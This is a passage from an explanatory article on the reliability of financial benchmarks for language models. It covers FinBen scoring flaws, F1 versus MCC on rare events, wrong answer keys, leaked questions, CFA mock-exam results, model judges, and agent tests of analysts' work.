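The problem is milder in the news summaries. The June version used each article's headline as the reference summary, so a longer, more informative summary shares a smaller proportion of its words with the reference. GPT-4's ROUGE-1 score was 0.20 and Gemini's was 0.39, and length alone could account for much of that difference. In a contest the group ran in 2024, teams trained their own models on 8,000 examples of this task, and the best one scored 0.53. The FinBen abstract reports that the contest entries outperformed GPT-4. According to the appendix, they did so on summaries but did slightly worse than GPT-4 in classification and did not match it in trading.

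Whether a format failure matters depends on who uses the reply. A bank that feeds labels into other software needs them in exactly the right form, so a score of zero for a misformatted answer is fair. For someone reading a chatbot's answer on a phone, "net sales rose by 12%" is at least as good as "12". A low FinBen score may therefore underrate a model for ordinary readers, and a high one partly reflects how well the model follows formatting instructions.

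### F1 and the Matthews correlation on rare events

The risk-management scores have the opposite fault. They can make a useless model look excellent because fraud and bankruptcy are rare. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 companies, 30 of which went bankrupt. A model that predicts that no company will fail is right about 970 of them, so its accuracy is 97% even though it identifies none of the bankruptcies.

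F1 is meant to be harder to fool. For any one answer, such as "yes", let $TP$ (true positives) be the number of cases in which the model gave that answer correctly, $FP$ (false positives) the number in which it gave the answer wrongly, and $FN$ (false negatives) the number in which it should have given the answer but did not. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

For "yes", the model has no true positives, so its F1 is 0, which is a fair verdict. Many researchers, however, report a weighted F1, which averages the scores for all the possible answers in proportion to how common each one is. For "no", the model was right 970 times and wrong 30 times, and it missed nothing, which gives $1940/1970 \approx 0.985$. The weighted average is

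$$0.97 \times 0.985 + 0.03 \times 0 \approx 0.955.$$

The zero for the rare answer has almost vanished, although bankruptcies were the whole point of the exercise.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, also uses $TN$ (true negatives), the number of healthy companies that the model correctly cleared:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

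It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the answers have no relation to the facts. If "yes" is the positive answer, a model that always answers "no" has $TP = 0$ and $FP = 0$, so the numerator and denominator are both 0. By convention, the score is then set to 0.

Another model might find 20 of the 30 bankruptcies and raise 50 false alarms. A lender could use it to narrow 1,000 companies down to 70 that deserve a closer look. Its accuracy would be only 94% and its weighted F1 would be 0.951, both lower than the scores of the model that always predicts "no". Its MCC would be 0.41.

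FinBen's table contains real examples. Xie and colleagues do not describe their F1 as weighted, but the figures make sense only if it is. They do print the MCC next to it and point out that weaker models tended to put every case in the same class.

| Dataset | Model | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese bankruptcies | Gemini | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Card fraud (28 unreadable numbers) | InternLM 7B | 1.00 | 0.00 |
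| Polish bankruptcies | LLaMA2 7B | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Polish bankruptcies | Gemini | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Lending Club loans | LLaMA2 7B | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Lending Club loans | Gemini | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Travel insurance claims | FinGPT | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Travel insurance claims | InternLM 7B | 0.89 | 0.12 |

Gemini scored 0.95 on the Taiwanese data, which is what a model would score by always answering "no" if about 3% of the companies had failed. On the Polish, Lending Club and travel insurance data, the model with the higher F1 gave answers that carry no information, so anyone choosing by F1 would pick the wrong model each time.

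The perfect score on card fraud is even stranger. A model that never reports fraud can reach a weighted F1 of 1.00, after rounding, only if at most seven of the 2,278 payments were fraudulent. With so few cases, the MCC is not much help either, because one lucky guess would change it considerably.

A model of this kind would reassure members of the public but could not help them identify companies likely to fail. It would answer "no" about every company, so it would be right about 97 times in 100 but miss every failure.

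A more basic defect in the table is that GPT-4 has the same scores, an F1 of 0.55 and an MCC of −0.02, on eight of the nine risk datasets. These figures appear in both the June and NeurIPS versions. ChatGPT and LLaMA2 70B also each have a single pair of scores repeated across the same eight datasets. The datasets range from 1,000 to 3,800 items and differ in how rare the positive cases are, so these cannot all be genuine results. Perhaps somebody copied one dataset's figures down the column. FinBen therefore offers no usable evidence on how GPT-4 handled fraud or bankruptcy.

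On the ninth dataset, the Australian one, GPT-4 has an MCC of 0.47, by far the highest in this area. This is odd because the dataset's values are meaningless symbols. The data have long been public, so GPT-4 may have memorized some of them.

### The leaderboard and MultiFinBen

In October 2024 the project became a public ranking, which Hugging Face's *Introducing the Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2024) presents as a way to find the best models for finance. The ranking's documentation, Open FinLLM Leaderboard's *Overview*, says that language models had struggled with American filings and failed the exams for financial analysts, and that the project aims to find out whether they "are ready now". *FinBen* is more cautious, and the ethical statement in its June version warns against basing any decisions on its material. The paper also notes that the benchmark's size, American market data and English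 texts limit how far the results apply.

Much of the same group published a successor, *MultiFinBen* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025). They criticise FinBen for giving too much weight to easy tasks. By their count, language models could exceed 60% accuracy on seven of FinBen's eight text-analysis tasks without seeing any worked examples, which inflated the overall scores. MultiFinBen has 34 datasets in five languages and includes scanned pages and recordings as well as text. It uses MCC alone for card fraud and share prices, so a model that never flags fraud now scores 0.

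Peng and colleagues sorted the candidate datasets by difficulty, using the average score of GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 70B. Datasets with an average above 60 counted as easy, and those below 20 counted as hard. They then kept one dataset for each combination of language, medium, task and difficulty level. GPT-4o scored highest of the 22 models, with 50.67% overall. Results across the models fell from 31.24% on the easy datasets to 6.63% on the hard ones.

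Peng and colleagues interpret this drop as a gap between what models can do and what real financial work requires. Part of the drop comes from how the hard group was selected, since it includes only datasets on which two leading models had already failed. A low score also does not always mean that the finance is difficult. The hard group includes ECTSum and FinQA, and GPT-4 had scored 63% on FinQA with a few worked examples. If the models failed on these two datasets because of the format, the new benchmark counts a formatting problem as a financial reasoning problem.

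The overall percentage is also hard to interpret because it combines accuracy, word overlap, correlations and a measure of trading returns. GPT-4o's 50.67% therefore does not mean that it got half the answers right. In the version that Peng, Qian and colleagues (2026) published in July 2026, GPT-4o scores 46.01%, again on a mixture of tasks. The lower score is more likely to reflect changes in the benchmark than a decline in the model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score does not show what the models of late 2026 can do.

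The 2026 version describes most existing financial tests as largely saturated, meaning that current models already score too high to be usefully compared on them. People in the industry still use these tests. *LLM BENCHMARK UPDATE* (2026), a March post on a forum of CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff, compares general and specialised models by their F1 scores on the PhraseBank and two other old text-classification datasets, all in FinBen. Such a comparison can help someone who needs to sort headlines, but it has almost no bearing on whether a model should answer a client's question.

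The Fin AI, the research group behind both benchmarks, now runs its main leaderboard on MultiFinBen, with 21 models and 36 datasets. Its newer projects mostly test longer tasks, including an auditing benchmark from October 2025, a simulation from March 2026 in which agents act as a company's chief financial officer, and a set of agent tasks in trading, hedging, reporting and auditing from May 2026. Conv-FinRe, from February 2026, tests financial recommendations made in conversation, which is closer to what the public might want from a chatbot than anything in the original FinBen.

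## Audits of the tests: wrong reference answers, leaked questions and unreliable marking

A benchmark score is sound only if the reference answers are right, the models have not seen the questions before and the marking is reliable. Several research groups have checked these conditions directly. Their findings matter more as scores approach 100%, as scores on FinanceBench have.

### Wrong reference answers

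Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, checked 1,330 questions from four public sets of financial calculations. Two of these sets are versions of FinQA and TAT-QA in which a short program computes each answer. Two graduate students reviewed each question, and two experts who had passed the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme settled disagreements. The group changed 208 questions (15.6%). Of these, 113 had a faulty question, usually because it was ambiguous or could not be solved, and 95 (7.1% of the total) had a wrong reference answer. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* cites similar error rates for two other tests, 5% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.5% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

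One faulty question asks for the yearly return of an investor who buys a five-year bond at 89.45 per 100 of face value, collects a 6% coupon (the yearly interest payment) and sells after four years, when market interest rates are 8.5%. The old reference answer was 3.77%, which cannot be right, because the coupon alone is worth 6.7% of the purchase price each year and the bond sells for more than it cost. The program behind the answer had calculated the coupon from the price instead of the face value. As printed, the program produces 1.99% rather than 3.77%.

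In the corrected version, the four coupons of 6, reinvested at 8.5%, grow to 27.24. The buyer of the bond will receive 106 a year later and so pays 106/1.085, or 97.70. The return is

$$\left(\frac{97.70 + 27.24}{89.45}\right)^{1/4} - 1 \approx 8.71\%.$$

A model that worked this out correctly got no credit under the old answer key. The question comes from FinCode, a set of 47 questions. Six of the set's reference answers were wrong, so a model that made no mistakes would have scored about 87%. Tang and colleagues tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek before and after the revision. One of them, R1, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

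| Question set | Questions changed | V3, before | R1, before | V3, after | R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 14% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CodeTAT-QA | 10% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| FinCode | 15% | 80.9% | 83.0% | 87.7% | 95.7% |
| FinanceMath | 30% | 58.5% | 71.0% | 59.5% | 83.5% |

R1's lead on FinCode grew from 2 points to 8, and its lead on FinanceMath nearly doubled. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor annotation had hidden how much better the reasoning model was. Poor annotation is probably part of the explanation, but they also changed the marking rules at the same time. The original rules allowed an error of 1% or ignored units and signs, while the new ones specify the form of the answer and allow an error of only 0.2%. On CodeFinQA, R1 gained 26 points although only 14% of the questions had changed, so at least 12 points must have come from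 something else, most likely clearer instructions about units and decimals.

Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, used a less laborious method on the University of St. Gallen's annual-report questions. He ran several models and reviewed by hand every answer marked wrong. He then revised 82 reference answers, about 3% of the set. Of these, 67 were incomplete and 15 contained claims that the report did not support. This method finds reference answers that made models lose marks, but misses any that are wrong in the same way as the models' answers.

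Better annotators would still get some answers wrong. The human baseline for these questions is 82.8% correct, set by people who worked full-time for weeks, without deadlines and with instructions to double-check everything. They had the most trouble with business segments, which companies often define in several ways at once, and with "key" financial figures, for which there is no agreed list.

### Leaked questions

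Benchmark questions reach training data mostly by accident. Developers collect text from the web, which contains the question files, copies of them and discussions of the answers. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people copy a new benchmark into code repositories and forums so quickly that developers can hardly keep it out of later training data. Where the training text is open, researchers can search it for leaked questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) did so and found that most leaked items included both the question and the answer word for word.

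The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training text, so outsiders need indirect evidence that test questions leaked into it. They can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends. A drop after the cut-off suggests that the model memorised the older questions, provided the newer ones are no harder. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) used this comparison on programming problems. More directly, outsiders can show the model part of a test item and ask for the rest. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that ChatGPT reproduced portions of well-known benchmarks. They can also reword the questions, since a model that understands a question should not depend on its exact phrasing.

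In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used web search, rewording and completion to check MMLU for leaked questions, with six fairly old models, including GPT-4o. They searched the web for 513 questions and flagged 13.8% because the results contained the correct answer and much of the question's wording. They then had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with a plain paraphrase, and to 54.5% when the new version described people or things instead of naming them. Some of this drop may come from the rewriting itself, because indirect descriptions are harder to follow and GPT-4o may have introduced mistakes.

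For the completion test, Reddy and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or a word of the question and asked the models to supply it. They report signs of memorisation for 72.5% of questions. That figure probably overstates memorisation, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The models reproduced a hidden wrong option exactly in 14% of cases, which is stronger evidence because the precise wording of a wrong answer is seldom possible to work out.

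There is less evidence on financial questions. Reddy and Karmakar flagged four of the nine professional accounting questions sampled from MMLU, but nine is too few to estimate a rate. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* also used the hidden-option test, and models succeeded far more often on two older financial sets, xFinBench and BizBench, than on newly generated finance questions. This is the best sign so far that financial sets have leaked, though another explanation might be that the wrong options in the older sets are easier to guess. Three of the four sets that Tang and colleagues corrected came from BizBench.

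A test's age does not prove that models saw its text in training. The sentences in the Financial PhraseBank date from before 2016. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) first assumed that every model had seen them in training, then withdrew the assumption as too strong after a test did not support it. *Profit Mirage* (2025) found that models do remember some financial facts very well, including past share prices, which matters mainly for simulated trading.

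Spörer kept the annual-report questions and answers off the web until publication. This protected the first results from leakage, but the full set is now public, so later models may be trained on it. Some of FinQA, the PhraseBank and FinanceBench has probably leaked into training data, but nobody has measured how many points this adds to models' scores.

### The Chartered Financial Analyst exams

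Professional exams avoid some of these problems because experts write them and publishers keep many of the questions behind a paywall. One example is the CFA programme for investment professionals, which has three levels. *THaLLE* (2024) reports that an average of 41% of candidates passed Level I over ten years. In 2023, ChatGPT failed mock exams for Levels I and II, and GPT-4 passed only the Level I mock.

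Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 980 mock questions. The questions for Levels I and II came from the CFA Institute's own practice material, and those for Level III from AnalystPrep, a commercial test-preparation company. All six reasoning models passed all three levels: OpenAI's GPT-5, two versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro), Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4. These were the best results:

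| Part of the exam | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I, multiple choice | 540 | 97.6% | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| Level II, multiple choice on case studies | 176 | 94.3% | GPT-5 |
| Level III, multiple choice on case studies | 132 | 86.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Level III, written answers | 132 | 92.0% | Gemini 3.0 Pro |

The abstract places the 97.6% at Level II, but the detailed results show that it belongs to Level I.

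The CFA Institute does not publish its pass marks, so "passed" means that a model cleared thresholds set by researchers. For Level I, Patel and colleagues required 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic. They took this rule from *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (2023), which estimated pass marks partly from candidates' reports on Reddit. For Levels I and II, the best scores are so far above these thresholds that the exact pass mark hardly matters.

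There is a good case for taking the results seriously, because the exams cover ten broad topics, the material was recent, and the profession itself chose what a beginner should know. GPT-5 and Grok 4 made almost no errors in quantitative methods, where earlier models were weak. A separate study of Level III, *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), found that leading models passed whether people or a model marked the essays. A current model will very probably explain correctly how bond prices respond to interest rates, and if it gives a bad answer about money, a lack of textbook knowledge is no longer a likely reason.

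Exam results cannot support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level analysts. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) notes that candidates also need a bachelor's degree and three years of professional experience to earn the charter. An exam can leave out abilities that people who pass it usually have, such as noticing that a client has left out a debt. Nobody has shown that language models that pass also have these abilities. The multiple-choice questions also supply all the relevant facts and three possible answers, including the right one.

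The remaining errors are concentrated in a few areas, including ethics. The three strongest models got 17 to 21% of the 24 Level II ethics questions wrong, and Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 11 of them wrong. In one question, two employees build an investment tool for their own use and offer it to their employer, who declines it. They then sell it to someone else and tell the employer. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the rules, but the reference answer is that neither had.

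Even exam answer keys can be debatable. One Level I question concerns the Modigliani–Miller theorem, which holds that, without taxes, a company's mix of debt and shares does not affect its value. GPT-5 chose the statement that any rise in the cost of equity must exactly offset the greater use of cheaper debt. This follows from the theorem, but the answer in the key is that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases, which is also true.

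### Model judges

Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, marked the written answers behind the 92% score. Patel and colleagues gave it the case, a reference answer and a rubric. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) list the common faults of such judges, drawing on earlier research and their own experience at the financial software company Prometeia. Four of these faults are especially relevant to financial answers.

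| Bias | How it could distort a mark | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Of two investment summaries, the judge prefers the one it reads first | Randomise the order and compare them both ways round |
| Length | A long, vague answer on pensions beats a short, correct one | Make conciseness part of the rubric |
| Authority | An invented reference to a tax rule raises the mark | Check facts separately from style |
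| Same family | A judge favours answers from its own maker's models | Use judges from several companies |

Position bias matters mainly when a judge compares two answers, and less when it checks one answer against a key. Length bias may have affected the exam results. Asking Gemini 3.0 Pro to reason step by step raised its written score from 86.6% to 92.0% but slightly lowered its multiple-choice scores at all three levels. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the written score may have risen only because the judge favoured longer answers.

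Spörer's results raise the same-family problem, because Claude Opus 4.6 marked most of the models and the two highest accuracy scores went to Opus 4.6 itself (88.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (86.7%). The ranking may well be right, since the judge worked from reference answers and fairly exact rules, but ruling out favouritism would require a second judge from another company or a sample marked by people.

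A judge's instructions can matter as much as its biases. The University of St. Gallen reported 91.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the earlier version of this test. In Spörer's version, the same model scores 76.6% and ranks thirteenth. Spörer added a few reports, reworded all six standard questions and tightened the marking rules, so the lower score is weak evidence about the model. The new rules are still lenient in places. An answer about key figures can pass with 60% of the figures in the reference answer, as long as it includes headline items such as revenue.

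Using several judges helps, but Payzun and colleagues warn that judges can have the same weaknesses and give the same wrong mark. They recommend keeping the judge's version fixed and reporting the worst failures as well as the average, in addition to the usual check against human marks.

### Right once and right every time

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong on the next attempt, even when the reference answer is correct, the question is new and the marking is fair. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* by running 18 models six times on each of 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

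If a model is right in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimated chance that $k$ runs are all right is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that is right in five of six runs has a single-try score of 83%, but the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all right is $5/15$, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues multiply this chance across the four questions in a family, so the strictest score requires 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models got 96 to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest score.

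GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors were spread randomly, it would get all 16 answers to a question right only about 70% of the time ($0.978^{16}$). Its strict score was higher, at 92.4%, because its errors fell mostly on the same few questions, run after run. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Asking a chatbot the same question twice is therefore a weak check. It can expose an unstable answer, but not a mistake the model always makes.

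These percentages do not carry over to financial questions. The group kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so they are harder for models than most easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure when tested on text alone. A similar test using household finance questions, such as the same mortgage described in four ways, would be more informative.

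Repeating a test can also show how large a model's errors are. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2 to write the same statistical program 20 times. The program had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Three of the programs did not run. Eight did about as well as middling entries from human experts in a 2016 competition, while two had average errors more than 100 billion times the normal spread of the data. This was one model on one specialised task, but an ordinary percentage score would have counted a near miss and an absurd result as equally wrong.

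The same thing happens with household calculations in *FinanceReasoning*. One question asks how much of a $250,000 mortgage a borrower repays in the first year. R1 said $4,634, and the correct answer is $4,597. Another asks for the taxable income from an employee share scheme. R1 said $3,000, and the correct answer is $4,200. Both replies scored zero, although the first error would hardly affect anyone's plans and the second could lead to a wrong tax return.

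### Rankings from flawed tests

A common defence of benchmarks is that their flaws affect every model, so the ranking can be right even if the scores are wrong. Payzun and colleagues, who oppose approving financial systems on benchmark scores alone, agree that the scores are useful for comparing and choosing models. Kearns adds that combining the many benchmarks for the same ability should give a better estimate of it than any single test.

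Good evidence supports this defence. When Tang and colleagues corrected the four financial sets, V3 and R1 swapped places on only one, where they had been less than a point apart. The strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam* lowered every score, but only two neighbouring pairs among the 18 models swapped places.

The defence is weaker when a flaw affects some models more than others, as leakage can, because developers train on different text. When Reddy and Karmakar paraphrased the questions in their test, GPT-4o moved from fourth place to second, because its score rose while the scores of the three models above it fell by 10 to 14 points. GPT-4o had written the paraphrases, which may have helped it, and 100 questions are too few for a firm ranking. Combining benchmarks would not correct for leakage if the same models had seen several of them. Kearns also found that earlier attempts to extract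 general abilities from many scores mostly reflected model size.

A benchmark ranking is reasonable evidence for choosing between two models when the gap between them is large and several tests agree. It is much less useful to a borrower deciding whether to check a repayment figure, because that decision depends on how often the model gets such figures wrong and by how much.

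## Agent tests of analysts' work

Most of the tests described so far check a model's reply to a single question, but an analyst's assignment involves more steps. An analyst asked whether an insurer's margins are safe has to find the filings, choose the right years, decide which of several similar revenue figures to use, do the calculation and write up the result. Since 2025, several companies have built tests around whole assignments like this. Most give the task to an agent with search tools and a calculator, then mark its work against a rubric.

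Vals AI, a company that tests language models, published an early version of its Finance Agent benchmark in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% on it at $3.69 per answer, according to The Decoder. *Finance Agent v2* (2026) is harder. It has 927 questions on company filings, at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst, and includes scores for 81 models.

### One assignment: Centene's rebates

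One of its questions concerns Centene, an American health insurer. US rules require health insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on medical care, known as the medical loss ratio, and to pay back the difference if they spend less. The minimum is 80% or 85%, depending on the type of plan. The agent must say whether "NYSE: CNC" had to pay policyholders a rebate in its 2025 or 2020 financial year. If it did not, the agent must say in which year the company came closer to owing one, and give both ratios.

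The agent has two hours and six tools: a search of the official US filings database, a web search, a page downloader, a search within downloaded pages, a calculator and a source of share prices. It first has to work out that CNC is Centene and find the right annual reports. Each report shows several years side by side, so an agent can easily copy a figure from the wrong column. Centene also calls the ratio the "health benefits ratio", so a search for the words in the question may miss it.

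The calculation itself is simple. With medical costs and premium revenue in millions of dollars,

$$\text{2025: } \frac{157{,}702}{171{,}556} \approx 91.92\%, \qquad \text{2020: } \frac{86{,}264}{100{,}055} \approx 86.22\%.$$

The difficulty is choosing the right denominator. Centene also reports a larger revenue total that includes services, and dividing by that total gives 83.11% for 2020, which is below the 85% minimum. An agent that picks the wrong line can therefore reach the opposite conclusion even if its arithmetic is correct.

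Vals AI publishes an answer that passed every check and scored 100. According to its first line, Centene owed no rebate in either year "on a consolidated basis", meaning for the company as a whole. According to a bracketed note directly below, the rule applies to individual plans, and Centene had recorded $238 million as payable under it at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025. The answer then describes Centene as having come closer to owing a rebate in 2020, when patients put off treatment during the pandemic. Yet the amounts in the note mean that Centene did have rebates to pay in both years, in the ordinary sense of the question. A policyholder who stops after the first line will miss this, although an analyst who reads the whole answer will find it.

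### Partial credit, gates and all-pass marking

Each question in Finance Agent v2 has a list of weighted checks. Some are dealbreakers, which are facts or figures that a satisfactory answer must contain. An answer that fails any dealbreaker scores zero. Any other answer earns partial credit,

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the mark on check $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. Vals AI also reports an all-pass score.

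Suppose the Centene question had five checks worth ten points. The 2020 and 2021 ratios are dealbreakers worth three points each. Naming 2020 as the year closer to the minimum is worth two points, and the 2020 ratio's distance from the minimum and the effect of the pandemic are worth one each. One answer leaves out the pandemic. Another uses the 2021 ratio for 2020, which also makes the distance wrong, but gets everything else right.

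| Marking rule | Leaves out the pandemic | Uses the wrong year |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, no gate | 90% | 60% |
| Partial credit with dealbreakers | 90% | 0% |
| All-pass | 0% | 0% |

The gated score is the most informative for someone who will act on the ratio, because a figure from the wrong year is useless to them, while missing background does little harm.

On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4% partial credit and 55.8% all-pass. The two scores allow a rough estimate of how its answers failed. If an answer that passes its dealbreakers but misses something minor scores about 80%, about 12% of answers fell into that group and 32% scored zero. Assuming 60% or 90% instead changes this split by only a few points. So when the best agent fell short, it usually got something essential wrong.

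Scores also differ greatly by type of work. The table gives the best score that any model achieved in six of the nine categories.

| Category | What the work involves | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Analysing a company's reported results | 84.8% |
| General quantitative | Comparing how long two retailers hold their stock | 81.8% |
| Adjustments | Correcting reported figures for special items | 60.5% |
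| Comparables | Ranking large banks by capital above the required minimum | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Working out what buyers paid for similar companies | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Valuing a company from its projected cash flows | 34.5% |

Agents are good at finding and summarising what a filing reports, but much weaker at making figures from different companies comparable or building a valuation. An overall score of 65% is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do a particular job. Overall scores are also a poor guide to small differences between models. The fourteen models ranked behind Gemini 4 Argon all scored between 57.9% and 61.4%, and they include GLM 5.3 Flash, which costs 10 cents per question, and Claude Fable 5.1, which costs $8.35.

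Changing the test can move scores more than changing the model. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* had 537 questions and marked only the final answer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on it and 51.5% on version 2. The company made the questions harder, narrowed the allowed rounding errors and introduced dealbreakers all at once, so nobody can tell how much of the 13-point drop came from marking. It now uses version 2.1 and no longer tests new models on version 2.

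### Marks for the working

*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) grades each step of an analysis as well as the result, because a long and otherwise sound analysis can reach a wrong result through a single error at the end. Most of the researchers work at Rogo, which has its own financial-research agent. Fifty-two finance professionals wrote the 928 questions, and 12 reviewers checked them. Two models grade the agent's searches, calculations and answer against rubrics with 15,656 criteria in all.

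One question is about Udemy, which sells online courses. It asks how much the annual recurring revenue of its business division would grow in a year if all customers behaved like its large ones and new customers added $25 million. The agent has to find the current revenue, $527.20 million, and the share that large customers retain from one year to the next, 97%. Then

$$527.20 \times 0.97 + 25 \approx 536.38, \qquad \frac{536.38}{527.20} - 1 \approx 1.74\%.$$

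A correct final percentage earns 10 of the 30 points listed, though the paper gives the total as 32. An agent that goes wrong only in the last division still gets 20 points, two thirds of those listed, despite its wrong answer. An agent that uses the retention rate for all customers loses at least 24 points, because every later figure is wrong too.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tied for the best rubric score, 58.8%. GPT-5.5 also had the best final-answer accuracy, 44.3%. Across the ten models tested, the rubric score was on average 16 percentage points higher than the share of correct final answers. The rubric score is useful to developers who want to know where an agent goes wrong and to analysts who will correct its draft. Final-answer accuracy is more relevant to anyone who will use only the final figure.

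Strong models outperformed weak ones mainly in finding figures and deciding what to count, and arithmetic was seldom the main problem. When an agent had found every input and chosen every definition correctly, nine of the ten models earned between 84% and 88% of the calculation points. These runs probably came from easier questions, so the percentages may overstate the models' skill at arithmetic. Some agents also failed to do any research. Wang and colleagues report that Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model, stopped without calling a tool in 83% of its runs, and they attribute its answers in those cases to prior knowledge.

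The test includes only questions that Rogo's own agent and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had already answered wrongly. As with the hard group in MultiFinBen, this selection guarantees a difficult test, so the low scores do not show how often agents fail at ordinary analysts' work.

### Harness effects in Samaya's FrontierFinance

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 are named FrontierFinance. Kensho Technologies and S&P Global published one in April, and Samaya AI, which makes a research system for investors, published the other in August.

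Samaya's *FrontierFinance* has 220 research requests and 11,543 rubric criteria. The simplest request, for the number of employees at US Steel, has seven criteria. One of the hardest has 300 and requires the agent to screen large biotechnology companies by the spread of analysts' price targets, then examine the top-ranked company's share price and shareholders. The score is the percentage of criteria that each answer meets, averaged over the requests. No single error fails an answer and no points are deducted, so an invented figure that matches none of the criteria does not lower the score.

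Samaya's researchers ran three models in two harnesses. One offered only the model's built-in web search. For the other, they adapted Vals AI's harness, keeping its six tools but cutting the time limit from two hours to 300 seconds.

| Model | Web search only | Vals AI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |

Replacing web search alone with the full set of tools more than doubled GPT-5.5's score but did not raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini was ten points ahead with web search alone and 13 points behind with the full set. A ranking of models tested with one set of tools may therefore not hold with another.

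The model and the harness both affect performance, and the effect of each depends on the other. The researchers conclude that the harness matters more, but their figures don't establish that. The nine models in Vals AI's harness scored from 30.5% to 49.2%, a spread of 19 points, while changing the harness moved scores by 0 to 23 points.

Tools can also introduce errors. Of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open, 26.7% were on websites that had not appeared in its earlier searches. The model supplied these addresses from memory, and they failed more often than those found by searching, either because the model had made them up or because the site blocked access.

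### Makers who rank their own product first

Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2% in *FrontierFinance*, the highest of the outside models. Samaya's own system scored 56.0%, at less than half the cost per request. The researchers attribute this to their harness, but the system also has custom models and its own index of financial data, so the comparison cannot show which of these made the difference.

Samaya has another advantage. Its experts wrote more than 4,500 requests, of which the company released 220 and kept about 4,300 for internal development and later releases, so its system may have been tuned on requests from the same writers, with the same kind of rubric. That would be legitimate product development, and the public can examine the 220 requests and the marking code. But the seven-point lead is weak evidence that the system would come first on someone else's test. VectifyAI's PageIndex,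 for example, scored far lower when IBM tested it than when VectifyAI did.

Some vendors report higher scores. In *We Scored 100% on the Finance Benchmark. Here's What That Actually Means*, Grosser (2026) reports that the spreadsheet product Sourcetable answered every question on Vals AI's benchmark correctly, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.5. These scores are probably from an earlier version of the benchmark, since the newer Opus 4.7 reached only 51.5% on version 2. If any of the reference answers are wrong, a product with a perfect score must have given the same wrong answers.

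### Deciding whether news matters

Analysts also spend much of their time reading news and deciding what to ignore. Harris (2026), in *Frontier Financial Judgement*, tested an agent on this task at the research company Sonto. Professional analysts invented 82 plausible events at companies in the semiconductor supply chain, such as ASML and NVIDIA, and a language model wrote them up as articles. Because the events are invented, the agent cannot search the web for what happened next. Harris placed each article among five real ones and two old company documents, for a total of 656 items. The agent had to say whether each item was new, how much it mattered to the company's value, and in which direction.

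GPT-5.5 did best, getting 71.1% of the individual labels right and all three labels right for 52.4% of the invented events. If its errors on the three labels had been unrelated, it would have got all three right for only about 35% of events, so the errors tended to fall on the same events. An agent that dismissed every event as old and unimportant could have got all three labels right for up to 22% of events, because 18 of the 82 contained nothing new. Three of the fourteen agents did no better than that.

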